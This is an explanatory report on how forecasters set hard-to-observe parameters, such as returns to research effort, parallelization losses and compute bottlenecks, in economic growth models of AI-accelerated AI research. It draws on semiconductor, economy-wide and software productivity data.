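# Estimating unobservable parameters in simulations of AI progress

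## What the unobservable parameters are and where they enter a model

A simulation of AI progress is a mathematical model that projects how fast AI systems will improve over the coming years. Economists and forecasting groups build them mostly to study the possibility that AI will take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement. The mathematics comes from economic growth theory, in which researchers produce ideas and ideas raise productivity. Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy built an early example, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023, and economists were still publishing new versions in October 2026.

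A model's parameters are the numbers that the modeller has to set before running it, as opposed to the outcomes (dates, growth rates) that the simulation produces. Some parameters have a long record, such as the growth of the computing power that companies use to train AI. Others, such as how much faster research would go if AI did all of it, describe conditions that nobody has seen. Modellers estimate these from other industries, economic data, AI's short history, measured speedups and expert judgment.

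### The research feedback loop

The models centre on a loop in which better AI supplies more labour for AI research. That labour and the computing power (compute) for experiments together make up research input, which produces better AI. The research organisation Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), co-written by Davidson, simulates this loop with compute held constant, so all progress has to come from software, meaning algorithms, data, fine-tuning and everything else that improves AI without more chips.

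Simulations track progress around the loop with two quantities. Software efficiency, written A, measures how much capability AI algorithms get from a given amount of compute, relative to a base year. If A doubles, developers can train an equally good system with half the compute. Effective compute is the physical compute used in training multiplied by A, and in most models it determines how capable an AI system is.

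Some models extend the feedback loop to the whole economy. In GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, investment pays for compute, compute leads to automation, automation raises output, and higher output pays for more investment. Epoch AI tells users to read the results as forecasts conditional on the parameter values, not as its own predictions.

### The idea production function

The step from research input to better AI needs an equation. Nearly all the models use one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for productivity in the economy at large:

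dA/dt = A^(1-β) · F^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which software efficiency improves and F is research input. (A suitable choice of units removes any constant in front of the right-hand side.) Economists call this equation an idea production function.

The parallelization exponent λ determines how much faster research goes when a laboratory adds research input all at once. Doubling the input doubles the speed if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because researchers working in parallel duplicate or wait for one another's results.

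The exponent β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find as A grows. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts A's growth rate by 29% if the research team stays the same.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for fitting this equation, emphasizes the ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort. If research input grows at a steady rate, software efficiency A eventually grows at r times that rate, so each doubling of research input then yields r doublings of efficiency.

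The ratio matters so much because of what happens once AI does all the research. Suppose that compute is no obstacle and that research input rises in proportion to software efficiency, since better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Then F can be replaced by A:

dA/dt = A^(1-β) · A^λ

growth rate of A = (dA/dt)/A = A^(λ-β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, with no further help from outside. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β-λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2), the eleventh doubling takes half as long as the first. With λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8), it takes twice as long.

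Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the two outcomes self-sustaining acceleration and fizzling out, with steady exponential growth only at the exact boundary between them. Taken literally, the equation implies that A becomes infinite in finite time whenever r stays above 1. Forethought therefore adds a parameter for the ceiling on how good software can get, and lets r fall towards zero as A approaches that ceiling.

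### What goes into research input

The derivation above assumed that compute was no obstacle. In practice, researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. When σ is high, a laboratory short of chips can compensate with more research labour, for example by designing smaller or better experiments. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

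Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this does to the threshold when AI can do all the research and compute stays constant:

- With σ above 1, the condition for acceleration is r > 1, as before.
- With σ equal to 1, r has to exceed 1 after multiplication by labour's weight in research input, a number below 1. If labour has a weight of one half, r must be above 2.
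- With σ below 1, research input runs into a ceiling that the compute sets, however many AI researchers there are. Progress then accelerates only if β is negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible.

Modellers often state the same parameter as ρ, where σ = 1/(1-ρ). A ρ of 0 is a σ of 1, and a ρ of -2 is a σ of one third.

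Before full automation, AI helps human researchers instead of replacing them. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise the effective output of a researcher's labour. It is easy to confuse with narrower measures, such as the amount of code written. In *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculates that researcher uplift is about 2.8 when code output has risen eightfold. The σ in the title concerns coding and other research work, not chips.

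The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI progress as a whole, after accounting for compute and other limits. It is usually smaller than the increase in research labour, and the gap can be very large. Forethought imagines a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times the research labour. The simulation's median assumption is that software progress would then be 8 times as fast. Forethought also attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing compute, so with compute constant, the multiplier on AI progress as a whole would be about 4.

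Some models separate out research taste, which is skill at choosing, designing and interpreting experiments. A laboratory with excellent programmers but poor taste would run many experiments and learn little from them. These models need additional parameters for taste, including how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one, and how quickly AI systems' taste improves.

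### Why nobody can look the values up

The models simulate a period in which AI does nearly all AI research, which has not happened yet. Past data come from a period when people did the research, so a modeller who uses them has to assume that the same equation will hold for AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption openly. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single research input, which lets them apply data on past human effort to future AI effort. It is also hard to check a finished model against the past. Thomas Kwa of METR, who published a short model of research automation in February 2026, considered such a test and judged it probably not feasible because there was hardly any automation before 2025.

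The technology level in the equation would be hard to measure even if history were a perfect guide. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that it has no natural units. Researchers infer it from proxies, typically the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score. Published estimates of the yearly improvement, collected by Cunningham and colleagues, range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because they cover different parts of the training process and different scales of model.

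Research input is no easier to measure. Counts of a company's employees include people who do no research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI researchers. Modelers also have to choose where a field's boundary lies. In computer chess, to use an example from Erdil and colleagues, the input could be the few people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one, which gives a lower r for the same progress. Erdil and colleagues add that in many practical cases no measure of input fits the record significantly better than λ = 0, the assumption that research effort makes no difference. Few people believe that assumption, so the failure to improve on it reflects a weakness in the data.

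The share of research tasks that AI can already do also has no direct measurement. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but published only the totals.

Other parameters describe hypothetical laboratories, such as Forethought's company with 900 times the research labour. The AI Futures Model, which the next part describes, requires an estimate of how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour and no additional chips. Its makers' 90% interval for that speedup runs from 2 to 201.

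### Two models, with 33 parameters and with 8

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the AI Futures Model, which follows the loop in detail. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. Human and AI coders together supply coding labour, which combines with experiment compute to set the rate of experiments. The model multiplies that rate by research taste to get research input. The idea production function then turns research input into software efficiency, which raises effective compute again.

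A run has three stages. In the first, AI gradually automates coding until it reaches a milestone called the Automated Coder, when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the second, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself without needing people. The December version estimated when the first milestone would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes with a given probability. An August 2026 update added two other ways to estimate this date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the leading AI company's revenue.

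All this takes 33 parameters. The modellers state that only some of the values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

A guess about a single parameter can change a forecast substantially. Kwa found that one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, made a smaller revision, shortening his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. This was one reason his median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

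Kwa wrote the simplified version partly in reaction to this sensitivity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has 8 parameters and leaves out both the time horizon and research taste. With the symbols above, its two equations are:

dA/dt = A^(1-β) · [(L/(1-f))^a · C^(1-a)]^λ

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C·A))^v)

Research input combines human research labour, L, and compute, C, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. Labour's weight in research input is a. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their labour on each of those rises by a factor of 1/(1-f), which is the researcher uplift. The uplift is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises as effective compute grows.

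Kwa derives the parameters from these assumptions:

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 (f) | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's weight in research input (a) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Parallelization exponent (λ) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further improvement (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
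| Human research labour (L) | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute (C) | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

The ranges allow very different results. Across the range for 1/v, for example, effective compute has to grow between about 4.5-fold and 67-fold to take AI from 50% to 73% of research tasks. Kwa calls the assumptions educated guesses, based on other timelines models and on asking around. A model with a quarter of the parameters is much easier to understand and criticise, but its remaining values are no better observed.

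### Drawing the parameters at random

Since no one can defend a single value for each parameter, modellers give every uncertain parameter a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer repeatedly draws one value from each distribution, runs the model with those values and stores the result. The output is a spread of outcomes instead of one date. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model came with a run of 10,000 draws, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In Kwa's model, the median draw reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032.

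The shape of each distribution is also a judgment. Kwa uses triangular distributions, which peak at one value and fall in straight lines to zero at both ends. Forethought uses log-uniform distributions, which give equal weight to equal ratios, so an initial speedup between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. Forethought's range for returns to research, after adjusting for limited compute, is 0.4 to 3.6. A log-uniform distribution over that range puts 58% of its weight above 1, where progress accelerates. Forethought's statement that progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate after full automation therefore follows from the two end points, without running the simulation.

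Modellers also have to decide whether the parameters vary together. Kwa and Tadepalli draw theirs independently. The AI Futures Project correlates the parameters for progress in coding with those for progress in taste, so a draw with fast improvement in one tends to have fast improvement in the other.

Taking more draws reduces only the error from random sampling. Tadepalli took 200,000 draws of six inputs, and 49% of them ended in self-sustaining acceleration. With that many draws, chance moves the figure by about a tenth of a percentage point. But Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of such an acceleration. The figure depends on the input distributions, which Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence.

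## Research productivity in semiconductors and other fields

Modellers who need a value for r, the returns to research effort, can borrow one measured in an analogue domain, a field with a longer record than AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) contains the best-known set of measurements. It compared research effort with progress across industries, products and firms, and found that effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

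### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues start from an accounting identity, in which a technology's growth rate is the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Rearranged, it gives:

research productivity = (growth rate of A) / (effective researchers)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Bui (2025) explains in slides that the economists count effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. A laboratory that spends $10 million when such workers earn $100,000 therefore has 100 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. Without this step, a pay raise for the laboratory's staff would look like an increase in research.

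The economists studied single products because of a rival explanation for the decline in the economy as a whole. If the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, each product gets the same attention as before, and research on it may be as productive as ever. These are some of the results that Bui lists:

| Case | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | rose 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
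| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | rose 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Corn, including crop protection | rose 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton, including crop protection | rose 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| Heart disease, counting clinical trials | rose 24-fold | fell 25-fold |
| Cancer, counting all publications | rose 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold |
| Listed companies over four decades, by sales | rose 14-fold | fell 40-fold |

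Where progress slowed, research productivity fell by a larger factor than research effort rose, as with corn yields, whose growth rate more than halved. Cotton is an exception to the article's claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere. The medical figures depend heavily on what counts as research. Bloom and colleagues had no spending data for individual diseases, so they counted scientific publications instead. For cancer, productivity fell 1.2-fold if all publications count, but 4.8-fold if only clinical trials do.

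### Converting the results into r

None of these figures is r itself (doublings of A per doubling of research effort). For chips, the conversion takes three steps:

1. Transistor density doubled about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. Over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014 that makes about 21.5 doublings.
2. Research effort rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. That is about 4.2 doublings.
3. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.1.

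For the US economy, A is total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. It grew about 1.5% a year, a rate that doubles it every 46 years. Research productivity fell 5.1% a year, so research effort had to double every 13.6 years to keep growth steady. Each doubling of A therefore took 3.4 doublings of effort, so r is 1/3.4, or about 0.29. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts the article's value at 0.32 and reports a median of 0.25 from its own replication.

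Semiconductors are the most famous example of falling research productivity, but they also have very high returns. This is because research productivity falls with each improvement, and chips improved far more than the economy did. Bloom and colleagues set the parallelization exponent λ to 1, which makes research productivity proportional to A^(-β). In chips β is about 0.2, so each doubling of density cut research productivity by only 13%. Over more than 21 doublings, it fell by a factor of 18. In the economy as a whole β is about 3.4, so a single doubling of A would cut research productivity by about 90%.

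This also explains why companies kept hiring chip researchers. Bui points out that research is most worth expanding quickly where each improvement does the least to make the next one harder. The 18-fold rise is therefore evidence against the view that AI research would stall.

### Problems with the output measure

The value of r depends on the units of A. The same research gives an r of 5.1 if A measures how many transistors fit on a chip, but about 2.6 if it measures transistor width, because halving the width quadruples the density. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which exponentially growing research eventually produces exponential growth in A. This rules out some measures, such as life expectancy, which rises linearly, but both transistor density and width meet the criterion.

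The units matter because the threshold at r = 1 applies only if research input rises in proportion to A. Doubling transistor density never doubled the number of chip engineers. An r of 5 for chips therefore shows that an industry can improve much faster than its research input grows, despite diminishing returns, but the gap between 5 and 1 can't be applied directly to AI.

The economy-wide figure has a different weakness. Economists can't observe total factor productivity, so they infer it from a model of the economy, and the result depends on the model. Erdil and colleagues give the example of China, where productivity grew 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004 if calculated from official output data, but hardly grew at all if calculated from another widely used series, which assigns China a higher output in 1978. If research effort had grown 5% a year, r would be 0.7 with the official data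 and close to 0 with the alternative.

Bloom and colleagues argue convincingly that such errors can't explain away their finding. Research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years, so research productivity could be constant only if true growth rates had doubled just as often, and nobody thinks they did. But this argument only shows that research productivity fell, and a simulation also requires the size of r. If official statistics had missed one percentage point of growth every year, research productivity would still have fallen, but r for the US economy would be about 0.5 instead of 0.3.

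### Problems with the input measure

The estimate of r for chips depends heavily on which companies' research is counted. In the versions of the calculation that Bui reproduces, research effort grew 4.8% to 5.6% a year under narrow definitions of semiconductor research and 7.6% under one broad definition. Density grew 35% a year, so these definitions put r between 4.6 and 7.3. Counting only Intel's research gives effort growth of 13.6% and an r of 2.6, because Intel was a tiny company in 1971 and its research budget grew much faster than the industry's. All of these values are well above the figure for the economy.

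Dividing spending by wages can also overstate how much research an industry has added, because the extra researchers it hires may be less productive than those it already has, as Erdil and colleagues note. The true r would then be higher. If the average ability of chip researchers had fallen 1% a year, for example, r would be 6.0. Bloom and colleagues tested the method on manufacturing firms by counting scientists directly. Research productivity fell 6.0% a year by that count, compared with 7.8% when they divided spending by wages, so the choice of deflator affects only the size of the decline.

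Spillovers are harder to deal with. Chip makers use optics, materials and software that other people's research made possible. Bloom and colleagues reply that their measure of research productivity covers everything that makes research more or less fruitful, including ideas from elsewhere. That is a fair defence of their claim, but a modeller wants to know what the industry's own researchers contributed. If outside research had supplied 10 of the 35 percentage points of yearly growth, the industry's own r would be 3.7.

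The economists tried to avoid fields with large spillovers. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, the economists explain that they left out the falling price of light because it depended on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all the relevant research. They therefore studied fields where research effort and progress are unusually easy to match, and these fields may not be typical.

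In a meta-analysis of independent estimates of the idea production function, Neves and Sequeira (2018) found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, as Erdil and colleagues report. This implies a β slightly above 0, far below the 3.4 for the US economy. This β alone does not determine r, which also depends on λ, and a second meta-analysis by the same pair found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. When β is small, small errors in it also change r greatly. With λ at 0.3, r is 3 if β is 0.1 and 1 if β is 0.3.

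### The re-examinations of 2025 and 2026

Economists have since re-examined the question using detailed records on American firms, and some reject the article's conclusion. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that the effect of research spending on a manufacturing firm's productivity rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It concludes that overall productivity stagnated despite this because the results of research now become obsolete faster, as rivals overtake one another more quickly.

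In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years to study how much research it takes to produce a patent and how much growth comes with it. Patents per unit of research rose. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this link stayed fairly steady. But the growth that firms achieved after controlling for patents declined. In the 2025 version, they also looked at high-quality patents and found little evidence of a long-run decline common to all firms.

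Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A patent is an addition to technology (dA/dt), while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, (dA/dt)/A. As technology advances, an addition of the same size becomes a smaller percentage. Patents per researcher can therefore rise while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls. Equitable Growth had already published a commentary raising this doubt about the original article's use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark.

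The two sets of results still imply very different values of r. If research grows steadily and every patent adds the same amount to A, the number of patents eventually grows as fast as A. Patents per unit of research can then keep rising only if A grows faster than research, which requires an r above 1. With an r of 0.3, patents per unit of research would have to fall. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that every patent adds the same amount to A. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in the law can alter the number of patents without any change in research, and a firm can split one invention into three patents without having any more ideas.

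According to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the original article's method outside the United States and found a similar result. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy found considerable consensus about what the data show. The intense debate is largely over why growth has been slow. An essay in the magazine Asterisk proposes that ideas have become harder to sell.

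*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, explains why the cause matters for AI. A huge number of AI researchers would solve the problem if low output per researcher is holding the economy back, but would help less if the obstacle is getting ideas to market. The second possibility is a reason for caution about AI's effect on growth in models of the whole economy, such as GATE. But the economy's r of 0.3 is probably too low for a model of software progress inside one AI company, because it includes all the obstacles after discovery, and the company can use a better algorithm the day its researchers find it.

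### Which field resembles AI research

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates for hardware and for several kinds of software. Together with the figures for chip density and the US economy, they cover a very wide range:

| Field | r |
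|---|---|
| Computing hardware, by cost | 7 |
| Graphics processors (the chips used for AI), 2006–2022, by cost | 5 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014, by density | 5.1 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The estimates differ a lot in quality. Chess has the best data, because the developers of the Stockfish program estimate how much each update improves its play and keep a record of every test. Epoch AI used the number of tests as research input and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For logic solvers and linear programming, it had only one average growth rate for each field, and it used the number of people who published relevant papers as research input. Forethought warns that the two hardware figures, which come from an earlier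 report by Tom Davidson, may be too high.

The figure for algorithms in general is the least reliable. It is a median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, few of which have much to do with research on algorithms. Gains also varied enormously around the median. Close to half of the algorithm families in the underlying study barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter took less than a year on average to double in efficiency.

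Epoch AI considers software research arguably the closest proxy for AI research, since in both people write code, test it and keep what helps. The argument for using hardware is that chip companies, like AI companies, spent decades pursuing a measurable target with fast-growing budgets, whereas a chess engine is a small project with a narrow goal.

Hardware is a seriously biased reference class because people choose it for the spectacular success of Moore's law. They don't take parameter values from fields that stagnated, such as an algorithm family that hasn't improved since 1980. The US economy is less prone to this bias because it includes slow fields as well as fast ones. AI has already progressed quickly, so stagnant fields are poor comparisons for its recent past, but they are better comparisons for what may happen later, when software gets close to its ceiling. A field's early record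 can mislead, as in cancer research, where productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then dropped steeply.

Another problem with all the software estimates is that computers got faster throughout the periods they cover. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers try more complex ideas. Forethought adds that each new scale of computing may have opened up easy discoveries, which would run out if the hardware stopped growing. On the other hand, more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same machines. After weighing these points, Forethought halved its best guess for AI software, from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

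### How far the spread should widen a prior

A prior is the probability distribution that a modeller assigns to a parameter before looking at direct evidence. A prior for r in AI should be wider than the margin of error for the most similar field, because it must also account for differences between fields, which are far larger. Using chess as the similar field, for example, gives a 95% range for r of about 0.5 to 1.1, which covers only the uncertainty about chess.

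A rough estimate for AI comes from treating it as another draw from the same population as chips (5), algorithms in general (4), logic solvers (3.5), linear programming (1.1), chess (0.83) and the US economy (0.3), using one value for each. A log-normal distribution fitted to these six values has a median of 1.6, a 90% range from about 0.3 to 10, and about a two-thirds probability of a value above 1. Without the US economy, that probability rises to 85%.

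Six loosely comparable numbers cannot support a precise distribution, and the problem with units also affects the share above 1. The useful result is the distribution's width, which exceeds even the range of 0.4 to 3.6 that Forethought used in its simulation. One decision about what to include in the list of fields changed the probability of acceleration by almost 20 percentage points, so a modeller who relies on analogue domains should publish that list along with the distribution. Direct evidence from AI can narrow the range, but errors in that evidence limit how much.

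### When research effort grows very fast

Research effort in semiconductors grew about 7% a year for four decades, but in the simulations it can grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The semiconductor data cover 4.2 doublings of effort, whereas Forethought's imaginary company has 900 times the research labour, an increase of almost 10 doublings at once. Nobody has observed whether β stays constant over such a range.

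Faster research would also get less help from progress in other sciences. Chip engineers had 43 years of that progress to draw on, but AI researchers who did the same amount of work in two years would have only two years of it, unless they also did the outside research themselves. An estimate of r from a slow-moving field may therefore be too high for a fast-moving one.

The usual method of estimating r, dividing the growth rate of output by that of input, can err in the other direction. It is accurate when both have grown steadily for a long time, but Erdil and colleagues recommend it only for rough estimates. A sudden surge in research effort shows why. Suppose an industry has λ = 1 and β = 0.2, so that its true r is 5, and its research effort has long grown 7% a year. If effort then starts doubling every year, the idea production function implies that A doubles only 3.9 times in the next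 three years, while effort doubles three times. Dividing 3.9 by 3 gives an r of 1.3, although the true value is still 5, because growth in A takes years to adjust to faster growth in effort.

Forethought avoids this error by comparing A with cumulative research effort. In the example, cumulative effort rises only 1.7-fold over the three years, and the calculation gives the correct value of 5. But this method works only if λ is 1. An industry with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 also has an r of 5, and its steady history would look identical, but its technology would double only 2.4 times in the surge.

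## How much is lost when more researchers work at once

How much a surge in research labour speeds up progress depends on λ, the parallelization exponent. Having 100 times as many researchers counts as 10 times the research input at λ = 0.5, but only about 2.5 times at λ = 0.2.

| λ | Speedup from 10 times as many researchers | Speedup from 100 times as many | Increase in researchers that doubles the speed |
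|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 2-fold |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 16 | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 4-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 32-fold |

These speedups assume that compute is no obstacle. A shortage of chips would reduce them further.

### Where the loss comes from

A company that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, because it can build a second factory identical to the first. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research has no such guarantee. If two teams make the same discovery, the second copy is worth almost nothing. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research in the age of AI, similarly warns that parallel projects may rediscover the same innovations.

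Duplication can grow quickly as researchers are added. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. On average, 10 researchers will test 9.6 different ideas, 100 will test 63, and 1,000 will test practically all of them. Going from 10 researchers to 100 multiplies progress by 6.6, which is a λ of about 0.8. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.6, a λ of 0.2. The models simplify by assuming that λ stays constant, which may be a poor approximation when the number of researchers rises very far.

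A manager could avoid the duplication by assigning each researcher a different idea, but coordination takes time. A group of 10 has 45 pairs of colleagues who might need to exchange results, and a group of 100 has 4,950. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell attributed the loss to slow communication between human brains. A big project is hard to divide among many people who only vaguely understand their own part in it.

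Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. Training an AI system, for example, is a long series of computations, many of which need earlier results. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but Trammell argues that shortening each experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a formula from computer architecture, Amdahl's law, to scientific progress. If a fraction f of the work goes S times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

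speedup = 1 / (1 - f + f/S)

Duraisamy uses the formula for the parts of science that AI could speed up, but it works equally well for a project that S people divide. If they can divide 90% of the work, 100 researchers finish 9.2 times as fast as one, and 10,000 finish 10 times as fast. With λ = 0.5, the speedups would be 10 and 100. The two formulas give nearly the same speedup for a team of 100, so it would be hard to distinguish them using data from such teams, but their results differ tenfold for a team of 10,000.

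The loss probably varies between fields and over time. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, argues that money speeds up research more when there are several approaches to try in parallel and tests give quick results, and less when researchers must solve one problem before starting the next.

### Evidence on the size of the loss

Economists call this loss the stepping-on-toes effect. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates of how much new knowledge increases when more resources go into research. The average elasticity was around 0.2, so doubling the resources raises the output of new knowledge by only about 15%.

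The estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure resources by labour or account for links between countries, and lower in studies of rich countries only. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias. Estimates are higher, too, in studies that use instrumental variables, a statistical technique that can correct for badly measured inputs. This suggests that 0.2 is too low, because errors in measuring research make progress look less sensitive to research than it is. For example, a modeller who measures research by counting patents could get a very low λ because of the changes in patent law that Erdil and colleagues warn about.

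It is also unclear how well results for countries apply to an AI company. A company should waste less effort, because it can tell all its researchers what their colleagues are doing, while a country's laboratories compete and keep secrets from one another. But the company would put all its additional researchers on the same problem, while a country can spread them over many fields. I expect the first difference to matter more for a small increase in staff and the second for a very large one, but no estimate of λ separates the two effects.

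AI's own growth record doesn't settle the matter either, because steady growth reveals only the ratio λ/β.

### How modellers choose a value

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model uses a λ of about 0.5 for coding labour. Its makers distinguish parallel uplift, which is like having more programmers, from serial uplift, which is like having the same programmers work faster. With λ = 0.5, serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift. The modellers' median estimate was that AI tools at leading companies in early 2026 had the same effect as employing 1.8 times as many software engineers, or as having the same engineers work 1.34 times as fast.

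The model has a similar penalty for compute, with an exponent of 0.65, so ten times as many chips for experiments count as 4.5 times as many. Research taste has no such penalty, because it multiplies the rate of experiments directly. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the modellers expect taste to drive most of any self-sustaining acceleration, and further gains in coding to matter less and less as experiment compute runs short. An error in λ should therefore distort their forecast of when AI automates coding more than their forecast of what happens afterwards.

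Forethought uses λ = 0.6 and says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence for the value. The simulation draws the exponent on labour alone, which is λ multiplied by labour's weight in research input, from a range of 0.15 to 0.6. If labour's weight is 0.5, as Forethought assumes, λ is between 0.3 and 1.2. This range excludes the meta-analysis average of 0.2 but includes values above 1, at which additional researchers would make one another more productive.

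METR's simpler model has a λ of 0.8 to 1, which looks far more optimistic because it applies to labour and compute together. Kwa puts the exponent on labour alone at roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so 100 times as much labour with the same compute would speed up research only 1.6-fold to 4-fold. Forethought's median for the same exponent is 0.3. Copying λ from one model into another without checking what it applies to could cause a large error.

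In the average run of Kwa's model, the number of human and AI coders grows faster than compute, so each coder has less compute. Compute growth still contributes more to research output than labour growth, because additional parallel labour adds so little to it.

The choice of λ affects the speed of an acceleration even if r, the returns to research effort, is known. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r-1)) times as long as the one before, where p is the exponent on labour alone and r already includes labour's weight. If r stays at 2, the eleventh doubling takes about 60% as long as the first when p = 0.15, and one eighth as long when p = 0.6.

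λ can also change the date at which AI automates research in the first place. A critic of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model lowered its exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 and left everything else alone. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, this delayed full automation by about five years under Davidson's best-guess settings, which had put it in 2040. Under the aggressive settings, which had put it in 2027, the delay was only two years. These are modest shifts for such a drastic change in λ.

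### Thirty copies at 30 times the speed

For its imaginary company with 30 fast copies of each researcher, Forethought treats the number of copies as parallel labour, which suffers the penalty, and their 30-fold speed as serial labour, which does not:

1. With λ = 0.6, 30 copies count as 30^0.6, or about 7.7 researchers.
2. Each of them thinks 30 times as fast, so effective labour rises 231-fold.
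3. Labour has a weight of 0.5 in research input, so software progress speeds up by the square root of 231, which is about 15.

The speedup depends heavily on the split between copies and speed. The same calculation would give a speedup of 7.7 if the company had 900 copies working at human speed, but 30 if it had a single copy working 900 times as fast. As λ falls, it takes more copies to match a given increase in speed. Matching a 30-fold increase would take 290 times as many copies at λ = 0.6 and 900 times as many at λ = 0.5.

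With λ = 0.2 instead of 0.6, the speedup for Forethought's company falls from 15 to 7.7. This is close to the median of 8 that Forethought uses in its simulation, but Forethought chose 8 as a conservative value after considering several methods, including surveys of AI researchers. It was cautious partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

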